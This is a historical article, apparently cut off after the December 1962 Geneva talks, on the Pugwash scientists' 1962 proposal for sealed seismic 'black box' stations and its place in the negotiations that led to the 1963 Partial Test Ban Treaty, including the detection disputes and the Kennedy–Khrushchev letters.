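# The Pugwash Conferences and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty

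## The test ban talks and the Pugwash meetings before September 1962

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private meetings at which scientists from East and West have discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons since 1957. The participants speak as individuals, not for their governments. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Jacobson and Stein call it the first major arms control agreement that the two Cold War camps formally concluded.

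Pugwash's best-documented contribution to the test ban talks is a proposal from its September 1962 conference in London to detect underground tests with sealed, unmanned seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes". The stations were meant for a comprehensive test ban, which the governments had been negotiating without success since 1958. The 1963 treaty does not cover underground tests, so it is odd that Pugwash often gets some of the credit for it.

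### Why underground tests were the hard case

A nuclear explosion in the open air is difficult to hide because it sends a pressure wave through the atmosphere, emits a burst of radio waves and leaves radioactive debris that drifts across borders. Bacher (1962), in *The Need for Detection*, recalled that American scientists confirmed the first Soviet test, in 1949, by collecting such debris high in the air. He had also just seen an instrument about the size of a portable television set that had detected the pressure wave from a huge Soviet explosion on 30 October 1961 three times as it circled the earth. Sound from even a small explosion in the ocean carries for thousands of kilometres. Tests in space were more speculative, but the proposed detectors would be carried on satellites, outside any state's territory. A government could monitor tests in all three environments by national means,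 which were its own instruments outside the territory of the state it was watching.

The debris from an underground nuclear test stays in the rock, and the only signal that travels far is a seismic wave. Detection means noticing that a seismic event has happened. Identification means telling whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion, which is much harder because thousands of earthquakes a year are as strong as a small nuclear test. An event that instruments detect but cannot classify is called an unidentified event. Finding out what it was requires a visit by an inspection team, called an on-site inspection.

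The Soviet government was very reluctant to let inspectors in. Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the American government had argued since 1946 that arms control without adequate controls was worthless. The more seismic events stayed unidentified, the more foreigners would have to travel around the Soviet Union to inspect them, so each side had a reason to prefer a particular estimate of that number.

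### The experts' system of 1958 and its troubles

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats began negotiating. Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, first called this a delaying tactic and then accepted. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. Their seismic evidence on underground nuclear explosions came from only one American test, Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT).

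The system they recommended was enormous. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference for American intelligence officers, lists 160 to 170 control posts on land, about ten ships, and some 30 specialists at each post plus supporting staff. A control post was a staffed detection station on a treaty party's territory, under some international supervision. In earthquake-prone areas, the posts would be as little as 1,000 kilometres apart.

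The experts based the number of posts on seismology. An explosion pushes the ground outward on all sides, whereas an earthquake pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others, so a clear first movement towards the source at even one station points to an earthquake. To use this test on 90 percent of earthquakes, the experts wanted at least five well-placed stations to get a strong signal from any event. They thought the system would identify at least 90 percent of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. It would still detect a one-kiloton underground explosion, but it could tell only a small percentage of such explosions from earthquakes.

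The method can identify earthquakes, but it cannot prove that an event was a nuclear explosion. Scoville wrote that without on-site inspection nobody could positively identify a deep underground explosion, even a large one, since the tester could always call it an earthquake. Even counting only events of five kilotons and up, he expected perhaps 100 requests for inspection a year. Inspection would also be difficult, because inspectors would have to look for recently used mine shafts and, if suspicion was high enough, drill many hundreds of feet for radioactive rock.

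The five-kiloton figure was a compromise. The Soviet side had insisted on discussing tests down to one kiloton, which Western scientists calculated would require about 650 stations and Soviet scientists 100. The West then suggested designing for five kilotons, which changed the Western estimate to 160 to 170 stations and the Soviet estimate to 130. The Soviet delegation accepted the Western number just before the end of the talks. Scoville took this, along with an earlier Soviet concession on sampling flights, as a sign that the Soviet Union wanted an agreement.

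Diplomats took over in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and at about the same time the three nuclear powers stopped testing, though no treaty bound them to do so. Just before this moratorium began, the United States had finished a test series with seven underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic records. American negotiators presented the results in January 1959 and said that small explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought.

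The Soviet side refused for months to consider the new data, then sent its seismologists to a second round of technical talks in November and December 1959. Barth describes a meeting that split along national lines over nearly everything, including the quality of the American seismograph. The most consequential quarrel was about how large a seismic signal an explosion of a given yield makes. With M for seismic magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the Americans fitted their data with

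M = 3.65 + log Y

and the Soviet scientists, who left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some of the magnitudes, with

M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

At one kiloton log Y is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. They agree at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was over small tests. The difference of about half a magnitude mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than slightly larger ones. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year, worldwide, were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The American formula raised this estimate to 25,000, while the Soviet scientists lowered it to 7,400 and finally to 3,000.

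Scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had worked out that a tester could weaken a bomb's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a large underground cavity. An explosion 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb might then go undetected by the whole network. Soviet experts dismissed the theory, and one of them, Mikhail Sadovsky, suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of arms control, defended the theory in the same talks, which suggests that the American position was not simply due to hostility to a ban, although Albert Latter, one of the theory's main developers, did openly oppose one.

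Barth argues that this failure led directly to the treaty of 1963, because the two sides could not agree on how to detect small underground tests and so settled for a treaty that left out underground testing. The technical dispute did give both governments grounds for their positions. But better data might not have ended it, since the Soviet delegation had come to defend the 1958 report, with an agenda that excluded any revision of the detection estimates.

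According to Time's *Russia*, the diplomats agreed on 17 clauses of a treaty, but the West declined to include small underground explosions until detection improved. In the late summer of 1961, the talks broke off and the Soviet Union resumed testing. Bacher put the Soviet series at around 50 tests and 120 megatons. The United States soon resumed its own tests. In November 1961, the Soviet government withdrew its earlier acceptance of inspection and proposed that each side rely on national means.

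On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties. One was comprehensive and kept on-site inspection. The other was a partial ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected the first because of the inspections and the second because it would have allowed underground testing to continue. The partial draft, proposed before the London conference met, covered almost exactly the same tests as the treaty the three governments signed a year later.

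### What Pugwash was by 1962

The conferences originated in a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read to the press in London on 9 July 1955. The manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died, called on scientists to meet and discuss how to avert nuclear war. Rotblat (2001), one of the eleven signatories, recounts this history in *The Early Days of Pugwash*. The organisers first planned to meet in New Delhi but abandoned the plan after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. They then turned to the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who had offered to pay for a meeting in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came in July 1957. They thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement.

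The scientists set up a Continuing Committee to organise more meetings. Eaton became an embarrassment because Americans saw him as pro-Soviet, and by 1959 the committee was cutting its ties with him, according to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*. When a news story still called the meetings his, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published a correction from the committee's American members, who said that three American, three British and three Soviet scientists ran them.

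Pugwash had no written constitution and no formal membership. The committee chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation, and one invitation did not guarantee another. The meetings were closed to the press, and participants were not supposed to attribute remarks to a speaker. Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist, had outlined three kinds of meeting early on: large public ones that would pass resolutions, smaller ones where scientists could clarify their thinking, and very small ones meant to influence governments. The American and British scientists they polled had little interest in the large public meetings.

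The Soviet participants attended as private individuals, but under official oversight. In *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse 2020), the historian Fabian Lüscher, drawing on the papers of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, found that the Communist Party's top leadership approved every member of the 1957 delegation. The delegation's head, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, filed a full report afterward, and its translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Rotblat, however, remembered the leading Soviet participants as unafraid to speak their minds, whether or not they agreed with official policy.

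This does not make Topchiev a mere mouthpiece. In 1960 he formally asked the committee to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat successfully opposed the idea as a propaganda exercise, and Topchiev then thanked him privately. This is Rotblat's own account, given four decades later, but it fits Lüscher's finding that the same people were loyal to both the party and their scientific colleagues.

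Western participants had the opposite problem. They could criticise their governments freely, but their governments did not much trust them. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe Rotblat and Rabinowitch as political outsiders who depended on better-connected colleagues to reach officials, whereas Topchiev and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn had direct links to the Kremlin. A Soviet scientist who was willing to pass on an idea from a meeting therefore had a short route to the country's leaders. These links eventually made Pugwash interesting to the American and British governments.

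### Moscow, Stowe and the question of detection

Kraft and Sachse date that change in Western attitudes largely to the sixth conference, held in Moscow from 27 November to 5 December 1960. The meeting matters for the test ban because of who attended, as recorded in a file of attendance lists that opens with *Participants in Third Pugwash Conference of Nuclear Scientists*. The Soviet participants included Sadovsky; Nikolai Semenov, who had taken part in the 1958 Conference of Experts; and Yevgeny Fedorov, who had led the Soviet delegation in both rounds of technical talks. The Americans included Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, who were both working for President Kennedy within two months, Wiesner as his science adviser.

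People who knew the detection problem thoroughly therefore attended the same meeting as people who would soon advise a president. The attendance list does not show whether they discussed seismographs there. *Disarmament and Arms Control* (1961), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the subjects of the Moscow meeting in broad terms as disarmament and world security, the dangers of the arms race, and measures for keeping the peace. In a panel discussion afterwards, one American participant hoped that the control system for a test ban might become the nucleus of the inspection system that a disarmed world would need. The remark was about why a test ban mattered and did not cover how to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

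The evidence for other early meetings is just as thin. Fedorov attended the third conference, in Austria in September 1958, less than a month after the experts had finished in Geneva. The declaration from that conference had a section on bomb tests, but it concerned their hazards. The Soviet Union had just resumed testing when the eighth conference met at Stowe, Vermont, in September 1961, and Rotblat later recalled that this "cast a deep shadow over the gathering".

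### Cambridge and London, 1962

Pugwash held two Conferences on Science and World Affairs (COSWA) within two weeks in 1962. According to the private *Notes on COSWA IX and X* (1963), the ninth met at Caius College, Cambridge, from 25 to 30 August, with perhaps 50 participants, and the tenth met at a London hotel from 2 to 7 September. The two Western draft treaties came out during the Cambridge meeting.

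That November, Freeman Dyson's *Pugwash 1962* compared the Cambridge and London meetings. Dyson, a theoretical physicist at Princeton, had gone to Cambridge to find out how Russian scientists thought about politics, and he was delighted with the meeting. Groups of ten or fifteen sat in old leather armchairs in undergraduate rooms, and the important conversations took place on afternoon walks between sessions. He called London, where three or four hundred people sat in rows in a lecture hall, "inevitably a total failure" by comparison. Kraft and colleagues count 175 delegates in London; Dyson's larger figure may include people who were not delegates. He granted that the London meeting served a purpose, since it elected a new committee and set policy for the next few years.

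At Cambridge, Dyson chose the group on security in a disarmed world partly because it was remote from the official negotiations. The group on weapons of mass destruction was closer to them, and it sank into "a dogged defense of official positions". Dyson's group talked freely for three days, then spent the fourth haggling over a joint text because the Russians wanted a written statement from every group, which they said they would circulate at a high level in their government. The physicist Leo Szilard said, "Now I am going to help you to write your statement," and left for good. Dyson thought the day was wasted and the text bland, and he saw friendly companions bargain hard once they felt they were speaking for their country. Still, the Russians could take an agreed text home, and the black box proposal would reach the governments in that form.

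Dyson also thought that the newspapers had misunderstood the East–West disagreement. He wrote that inspection was "a comparatively minor" problem and that the real quarrel was about speed, because the Soviet side wanted to eliminate the means of delivering nuclear weapons within 18 months, while Westerners could not imagine carrying out a disarmament agreement in less than ten years. *Faculty Group Speaks On Consequences Of Pugwash Conference* (Bevard, 1962) reports that other participants, at a Harvard panel on the September conference, called inspection the principal stumbling block to both a test ban and disarmament. They probably differed partly because Dyson had spent his week on general disarmament, where speed could well matter more. A test ban takes effect all at once, so there is no timetable to dispute, and by the summer of 1962 the disagreement over a comprehensive ban was very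 largely about inspection.

Dyson's report contains little about the London meeting beyond Russell's opening speech, the elections and a public statement that went very far towards the Soviet position on disarmament. It does not mention seismic stations.

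## How sealed seismic stations were meant to work

Three American and three Soviet scientists signed the London statement on seismic stations. They proposed that sealed, automatic instruments record ground motion inside the countries that joined a test ban. According to Jacobson and Stein, the scientists expected the stations to produce so much objective data that an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections".

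### The London design

Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, transcribe a White House tape on which Wiesner gives Kennedy a copy of the statement. Kennedy then reads out a description of the stations, almost certainly from it. The host government would install the stations itself. They would be sealed against tampering and could be self-contained, with their own power supply, clock, seismometer and recorder. From time to time the host would return the instruments to the international commission, which would inspect and repair or replace them. The host would also give the commission all the records to analyse.

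Under this plan, Soviet crews could do all the travelling, so no foreigner had to enter the Soviet Union to collect data. A broken seal or an altered instrument would be discovered at the next check.

Wiesner said that if records from stations outside the country were not enough to classify an event, the commission would check those from the unmanned stations nearer to it. He suspected that in a large fraction of cases these would show that the event was probably an earthquake. Some events would always remain unclassified, and inspectors would be needed for those.

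The design soon changed. In December 1962 the Soviet government said that foreign staff could take part in delivering and replacing the boxes, which would also involve Soviet aircraft and personnel. The FAS Newsletter (1963) reported that witnesses at congressional hearings the following March described large underground vaults that would stay sealed between visits from the commission's staff. Because the vaults could not be flown to the commission for checking, this version required regular foreign visits, which the London design had avoided.

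### An earlier American proposal

Three years earlier, in 1959, the Berkner Panel, a group of scientists advising the American government on seismic detection, had proposed large numbers of unmanned stations to get around the technical problems of the 1958 control system. The proposal was awkward for the American ambassador in Geneva, who, as Jacobson and Stein point out, was arguing at the time that only an international staff could guarantee honest readings from the instruments. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, exploited the contradiction.

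By late 1962 the Soviet side was recommending sealed instruments and American officials were doubting them, roughly the reverse of their earlier positions. But the Soviet government wanted unmanned stations to replace control posts and inspections, while the earlier American suggestion, as FAS described it, was that they might supplement both.

### Why distance matters

The first wave to arrive from an earthquake or an explosion is a compression wave, which pushes and pulls the rock along its path. The 1958 experts relied on the direction of its first movement to recognise earthquakes. That movement is brief and often faint, and wind, surf and traffic constantly shake the ground. If the first movement is smaller than this background noise, a seismologist may see only the later, larger swings and get the direction wrong. Waves weaken as they travel, so a station near the event usually records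 the first movement more clearly.

A nearby station also helps to measure the depth of focus, which is how far below the surface the event started. Nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down, so an event that deep must be an earthquake. Depth is hard to measure from distant stations because waves from a shallow event and from a deeper one that started slightly later can reach them at almost the same times. A nearby station can distinguish the two because the deeper event is further from it. Wiesner told Kennedy's advisers that if some stations are close to an event, "you can usually tell the difference".

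Before a station could be sealed, the two sides would have had to agree on the seismograph inside it, and they had already quarrelled about that. During the technical talks of late 1959, they found that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report differed on how the seismograph should magnify and respond to ground motion. American scientists had a seismograph built to the Soviet reading and installed it in Oklahoma on 9 December, beside one of their own type. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument built to the Soviet reading was considerably worse at showing the direction of the first movement. A single earthquake was a limited test, however, and the Soviet scientists continued to object to data from the American instruments.

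Having the commission analyse the records also settled little, because the two sides had never agreed on rules for interpreting them. In 1959 the Soviet scientists proposed classifying an event as an earthquake if it occurred deeper than human technology could reach or in a densely populated area. The Americans replied that these were political judgements and that the Soviet criteria as a whole would have classified two American underground tests, Blanca and Logan, as earthquakes. Fedorov complained that under the American criteria most recorded events would remain under suspicion. The Americans agreed, but said that no better criteria were possible with existing knowledge.

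### What the Vela programme found

On 7 July 1962 the Department of Defense released preliminary results from Vela, the American research programme on detecting nuclear tests. They implied that detecting and identifying tests might be easier than earlier studies had indicated. A week later Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, reportedly said on arriving at Geneva airport that international stations inside the Soviet Union might not be necessary if non-nuclear countries cooperated. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, Washington cabled Dean the same day that it had not decided to give up control posts in the Soviet Union or to reduce the number of inspections.

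Witnesses at the March 1963 hearings said the Soviet Union had only a third to a half as many earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of a given size as the Americans had expected. This moved the American estimate back towards the lower numbers that Soviet scientists had defended in 1959. Stations several thousand kilometres away could detect events of magnitude 4.0, equivalent to about two or three kilotons. Researchers had reduced background noise by putting seismometers in deep wells or combining many of them in an array, which made the first movement easier to see. They had also become better at measuring depth, so they could identify many deep earthquakes from far away.

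The American position had begun to shift by the previous August. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001) transcribes a meeting on 1 August 1962 at which William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, said that stations outside the Soviet Union could now detect events better than before, without any contribution from Soviet posts. Kennedy understood that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought six inspections a year would be enough, rather than the 12 to 20 the United States was asking for, but he added that this was not the government's position. The Vela results meant that the black boxes were needed less for detection. If outside stations could already detect most events, a box inside the country would be useful mainly for identifying them.

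### How many stations

The London statement called for "enough" stations but did not give a number. Khrushchev offered two or three on the territory of each nuclear power, plus others near its borders. On the tape, Wiesner responded that "it has to be hundreds" and that two or three would make no difference. But he added that an earlier study had found that 100 or 200 stations would help substantially, "or maybe 50", and that he had a new study under way to find the right number.

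Rough geography shows why he started so high. The Soviet Union covered about 22 million square kilometres, and Wiesner thought earthquake areas took up perhaps a quarter of it. If three stations shared that quarter equally, each would cover a circle with a radius of nearly 800 kilometres. With 200 stations, the radius would be less than 100 kilometres, so only the larger network would reliably have a station close to an event.

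In the talks of January 1963, however, American negotiators reportedly wanted at least seven to ten stations rather than hundreds. Ten stations in the earthquake areas would each cover a radius of about 420 kilometres. That is slightly denser than the 1958 control posts, which were to be 1,000 kilometres apart, but much sparser than Wiesner had in mind. Better stations outside the Soviet Union may explain some of the change, but the Soviet government would also have rejected a demand for hundreds.

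### Where to put them

Soviet earthquakes happen mostly in a few places. Wiesner showed Bohlen and Thompson, two former ambassadors to Moscow, maps on which 60 percent of the earthquakes were around the Kuril Islands in the Pacific, many of them under water. The great bulk of the country probably had less than one earthquake a year. Dean used Soviet statistics to list the earthquake areas as the Kamchatka peninsula and the sea to its south, the Pamir mountains, the area west of Outer Mongolia and the region north-east of Turkey.

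On 10 December 1962 the Soviet Union proposed sites near Yakutsk, Kokchetav and Bodaibo. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, written on 28 December and published in January, Kennedy (1963) objected that all three lay outside the areas of highest seismicity. He thought they would help to detect events but doubted they would help as much to identify earthquakes. He asked for several stations around Kamchatka and several around Tashkent, and suggested that sites in northern Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number needed on Soviet soil.

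The distances support him, since Kokchetav is about 1,300 kilometres north of Tashkent and Yakutsk is almost 2,000 kilometres from the main city of Kamchatka. The Soviet sites also did not match Khrushchev's September letter, which had put the stations in the areas with the most frequent earthquakes. In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of them.

The seven to ten stations on the American list reportedly included several in the heart of western Russia, where earthquakes are rare. Stations there would have helped identify few earthquakes, but they could have helped detect a secret test. In his letter, Kennedy argued that an unidentified event in such an area would be especially suspicious.

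### Tampering, and the case for radio

Kennedy asked Wiesner whether the Soviet side could "bug" the instruments. Wiesner thought it would be pretty hard, because stations outside the country would provide a calibration. A strong earthquake would register at both the sealed and outside stations, so a sealed box whose record did not match the others would be either faulty or doctored. This check is weaker against someone who tampers with the box only around the time of a small test. Kennedy's letter proposed a more direct check, in which American or international observers would visit periodically and place portable seismometers on the station's own pedestals.

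Soviet officials worried about forgery too. Wiesner said that when the Americans promised to inspect only where a seismic event had occurred, the Russians answered that the Americans could fake the record. A trusted station on Soviet soil could have given the Soviet government some protection against this, because its record should also have shown any real event strong enough to register abroad.

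Another weakness of the London plan was that if the host returned the records only periodically, nobody outside would know that a station had stopped until the next delivery. The host could disable a station just before a test, and the failure could look like a flat battery. Thompson suggested a radio readout that outsiders could monitor constantly, so that they would notice at once if a station stopped working. Quick reporting would also let inspectors reach a suspicious site sooner, while any traces were fresh.

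Wiesner wanted regular communication but was not sure it was necessary, and did not want to insist on it until he could prove it was. Radio would have made the stations more complicated, and early in 1963 the Soviet representative in Geneva was already hinting at objections to "complicated" methods of supervision.

### How many inspections would remain

Bohlen objected to Wiesner that the only events of interest were the ones the boxes would fail to resolve. Wiesner accepted that a determined cheat could get away with one or two explosions under any system. He wanted assurance against a long series of tests, which he thought nobody could hide. Senator Thomas Dodd, who opposed the treaty, would not accept even that much risk. In a letter that the FAS Newsletter reprinted, he complained that the government could promise only a probability of detecting a whole series. The two men disagreed about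 how much undetected testing the United States could tolerate, and better boxes would not have settled that.

The British government also thought that some inspections would still be necessary with the boxes in place. The minister Joseph Godber told Parliament on 19 December 1962 that unmanned stations could help with detection and, if correctly sited, to some degree with identification, but that they could not identify every event (Hansard, 1962).

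Dean (1963) recalled in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the United States had asked for one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had estimated at most 60 such events a year in their country, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists expected more, and the upper figure was 100 events, or 20 inspections. At the same ratio, a quota of three inspections would cover only 15 unidentified events.

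Witnesses at the March 1963 hearings said that the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 each year. National stations could definitely identify 20 of them and would have some evidence that another 75 were earthquakes. The remaining 75 would stay unidentified without data from the sealed automatic stations or other sources. Witnesses expected the sealed stations to improve identification by 15 to 60 percent. If those percentages apply to the last 75 events, between 30 and 64 would remain unidentified.

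| Case | Unidentified events a year | Inspections at one in five |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most that a quota of three could cover | 15 | 3 |
| 1963 estimate, boxes at their best | 30 | 6 |
| Soviet scientists' maximum, according to Dean | 60 | 12 |
| 1963 estimate, boxes at their worst | 64 | 13 |
| 1963 estimate, no boxes | 75 | 15 |
| Upper limit of Dean's rule | 100 | 20 |

So good boxes could have cut the quota by more than half. To bring it down to three, they would have had to identify 60 of the 75 events, or 80 percent, well above the most hopeful estimate. By March the United States was proposing seven inspections, close to the number Dean's rule gives for the best-performing boxes. But the proposal was also based on other evidence, such as intelligence reports and whether an event had happened in deep water or somewhere very remote.

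The right ratio of inspections to unidentified events depends on how much risk of discovery would deter a government from cheating, so seismology does not fix it at one in five. Suppose that five of the 75 unidentified events were secret tests and that inspectors chose sites at random. With 15 inspections they would have about a two-thirds chance of visiting at least one test site, and with three inspections only about one chance in five. Dean thought that a quota of three was even less useful than it appeared. He told the Soviet deputy foreign minister that the United States would always need to keep an inspection in reserve, so it would effectively have only one to use.

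Inspectors who reached the right place might still find nothing. Before the 1959 talks, the Stanford Research Institute studied inspection during an American test series and concluded that inspectors would have a relatively small chance of recovering radioactive debris from a hidden explosion. The American delegation mentioned the problem in Geneva but chose not to stress it, and the Soviet side briefly denied it.

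## How the proposal passed from the conference to the governments

Three Americans (David Inglis, Richard Leghorn and Alexander Rich) and three Soviets (Lev Artsimovich, Yuri Riznichenko and Igor Tamm) signed the London statement. The Soviets had more experience of the official talks. Tamm had taken part in the Conference of Experts in 1958, and Riznichenko had presented the Soviet seismic research programme to Western scientists in Geneva in May 1960.

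### Whose idea it was

Three weeks after the conference, Khrushchev credited the idea to two British scientists, Edward Bullard, a geophysicist, and William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). Kennedy's reply of 8 October, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, praised both men's suggestions. But on 28 December Kennedy wrote that the plan had been "reported to me as a Soviet proposal". He added that none of the American signers was a seismologist, represented the government or had discussed the matter with responsible officials. British Pugwash (2025) instead credits American and Russian scientists.

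Jacobson and Stein treat the British attribution as an error that puzzled Western officials when Khrushchev repeated it in December. They were writing in 1966, when the autumn letters were still secret, and do not mention that Kennedy had accepted the same attribution in October. Kennedy may have copied the names from Khrushchev's letter, although Wiesner had already given him the London statement.

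The idea quite possibly came from Britain. *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963) lists Bullard and Penney among the participants at Cambridge, along with Leghorn and all three Soviet signers. They could have discussed the idea there a few days before the London conference. But it was not new in 1962, since advisers to the American government had proposed unmanned stations three years earlier. Khrushchev and Kennedy also each had a motive for crediting the other side, because Kennedy could hardly dismiss a Western idea as a Soviet trick and was less committed to a plan that came from Soviet scientists.

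### From London to Moscow

Brennan, who worked at the Hudson Institute, an American research centre, drafted the notes for a small circle of readers just after the London conference. In them, he described Soviet participants taking ideas home on paper. At a lunch in Cambridge, Brennan argued to Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general, that inspectors need not endanger mobile missiles, because the inspectors' reports could be delayed until the missiles had moved. Talensky kept the sheets they had been writing on, though no one had suggested it.

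Brennan explained the same idea to Artsimovich in London, and also drew a nuclear weapon with a combination lock that only a distant headquarters could open. Artsimovich quickly objected that an enemy would want to attack the headquarters. Brennan gave him the drawings, which he pocketed. Brennan was certain that Artsimovich would take the ideas home, but did not know whether he still had close contact with the Soviet weapons programme.

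The notes show that one signer of the seismic station proposal took other technical ideas home from the same conference, but they do not mention the stations, so they are only indirect evidence of how the proposal reached Moscow. Khrushchev's letter is more direct evidence. He wrote that the American scientists who approved the plan were, "as I was told, very prominent ones", so someone had evidently briefed him on the meeting.

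Soviet participants could show a Western proposal to officials at home much more easily than they could publish it. Brennan and other participants had been planning an international journal on arms control, but their Soviet colleagues told them in London that a Russian edition could not yet circulate freely in the Soviet Union.

### Khrushchev's version and Kennedy's answer

Khrushchev sent his letter of 28 September 1962 to Kennedy through a secret channel. It also covered Berlin and Cuba. He wrote that national means were already adequate to detect every kind of test, but that he would accept automatic stations to remove American doubts. He offered two or three on the territory of each nuclear power, in the areas with the most earthquakes, and others near the borders.

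Khrushchev changed the London plan considerably. He proposed very few stations and mentioned neither the international commission nor the few inspections that the six scientists had expected. He described the idea as "a sort of mechanical control without men" and concluded that the scientists already agreed.

Khrushchev made a second offer in the same letter. If the West was not ready for a comprehensive ban, he would sign a treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and water, provided that all nuclear powers also stopped testing underground while they negotiated about those tests. He suggested that this moratorium last five years. If the two sides had still not agreed by then and the United States resumed underground testing, the Soviet Union would consider itself free to test in the atmosphere again.

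He objected to a partial treaty without a moratorium because the public would think the arms race was ending while the nuclear powers went on improving their weapons underground. But the moratorium he required would have stopped American underground tests for five years without inspection, and so given him much of what he wanted from a comprehensive ban.

Kennedy discussed the letter with Bohlen and Thompson the next day. In Naftali and Zelikow's transcript of the tape, Bohlen asks whether this is the first time Khrushchev has brought up automatic stations, and Thompson seems to think it is. Kennedy wonders what happened at Pugwash. When Wiesner, his science adviser, joined them later, Kennedy asked what the scientists had said but did not mention Khrushchev's letter, so Wiesner was assessing the plan without knowing that Khrushchev had just adopted a version of it.

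The moratorium may have come up partly because of a careless remark. Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, had met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 18 September. The president thought Robert had mentioned a pause of perhaps six months in underground testing, but Khrushchev wrote as if Kennedy had accepted a moratorium in principle. Thompson guessed that the Soviets would settle for three years, but Kennedy saw little advantage in "an unpoliced moratorium for three years".

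In his reply of 8 October, Kennedy called the stations worth "intensive development" but wrote that his scientists believed many more than two or three would be needed. He also wanted "a modest number of on-site inspections" but gave no figure. He rejected the five-year moratorium, saying he could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if talks on underground tests failed. He thought the two governments were "within striking distance" of a treaty on the other three environments and hoped to have one by 1 January 1963.

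By early October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had each offered a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as the 1963 treaty later did. They disagreed about whether underground testing could continue while they negotiated a ban on it.

On 6 November, the United Nations General Assembly tried to bridge this gap by recommending that the powers sign a partial treaty and suspend underground tests for a limited time if they had no comprehensive treaty by 1 January. The United States and Britain had added a requirement for international assurances on detection, which the Soviet bloc opposed. In Geneva, Soviet delegates then argued against any time limit on the suspension, although Khrushchev had privately offered a five-year limit.

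### The dispute over what Dean had said

The Cuban missile crisis interrupted the correspondence in October. The State Department notes that on 28 October, as the crisis ended, Khrushchev proposed continuing to discuss nuclear weapons and disarmament, and Kennedy gave priority to a test ban and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

Dean met Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York on 30 October and 7 November. Khrushchev later wrote that Dean had said at the first meeting that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Dean denied it. By his account, Kuznetsov asked at that meeting about two or three stations and two or three inspections, and Dean answered "emphatically no", adding that the Soviet side would find the Americans reasonable if it accepted the principle of inspection.

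At the second meeting, according to Dean, Kuznetsov read out in English a memorandum from Khrushchev. It allowed at most two or three automatic stations and two or three inspections "by invitation", and Dean could not tell whether inspectors would have a definite right to come. Kuznetsov reminded Dean of his earlier reference to a "small" number. Dean said he meant eight to ten inspections, and about as many staffed stations under international supervision. He said he had no authority to accept automatic stations and distrusted the Pugwash reports because no trained American seismologists had attended. Kuznetsov replied that in that case there could be no agreement.

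Dean wrote this account in February 1963, more than three months after the meetings, and he was defending himself. But he had reported the second conversation to Washington at the time, and a State Department colleague had been with him. Jacobson and Stein also accept that he mentioned eight to ten, although they place Kuznetsov's reading of Khrushchev's text at the first meeting.

In late October, Wiesner met Fedorov, whom he knew from Pugwash, in Washington. Wiesner told him that if the Soviet Union again accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably reduce its own demand, then at least 12. Jacobson and Stein write that Wiesner wanted to restart the negotiations and did not mean that three or four would do. Soviet delegates later claimed that he had asked for two or three. American delegates denied the Soviet account of Dean's talks but never denied the Soviet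 account of Wiesner's, which hurt the American case with the countries outside the alliances.

Some American scientists had also said privately during the Pugwash meetings that the West would be satisfied with very few inspections. The Soviet government had therefore heard "very few" from scientists, "modest" from Kennedy and "small" from both Dean and Wiesner. Before November 1961 it had itself offered up to three inspections a year, so it could easily have thought the Americans would now accept that number. Khrushchev later said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to renew the offer on this understanding. If Dean's account is right, though, Kuznetsov had heard the figure of eight to ten inspections six weeks before Khrushchev made the offer in writing.

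### The letters of December and January

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, in which the nuclear powers negotiated alongside allies and eight non-aligned countries, met again in Geneva on 26 November. A week later, the Soviet delegation proposed automatic stations to the committee for the first time. Western delegates said the stations could at most reduce the number of control posts and inspections. They wanted experts to examine the details, but the Soviet delegation wanted agreement in principle first.

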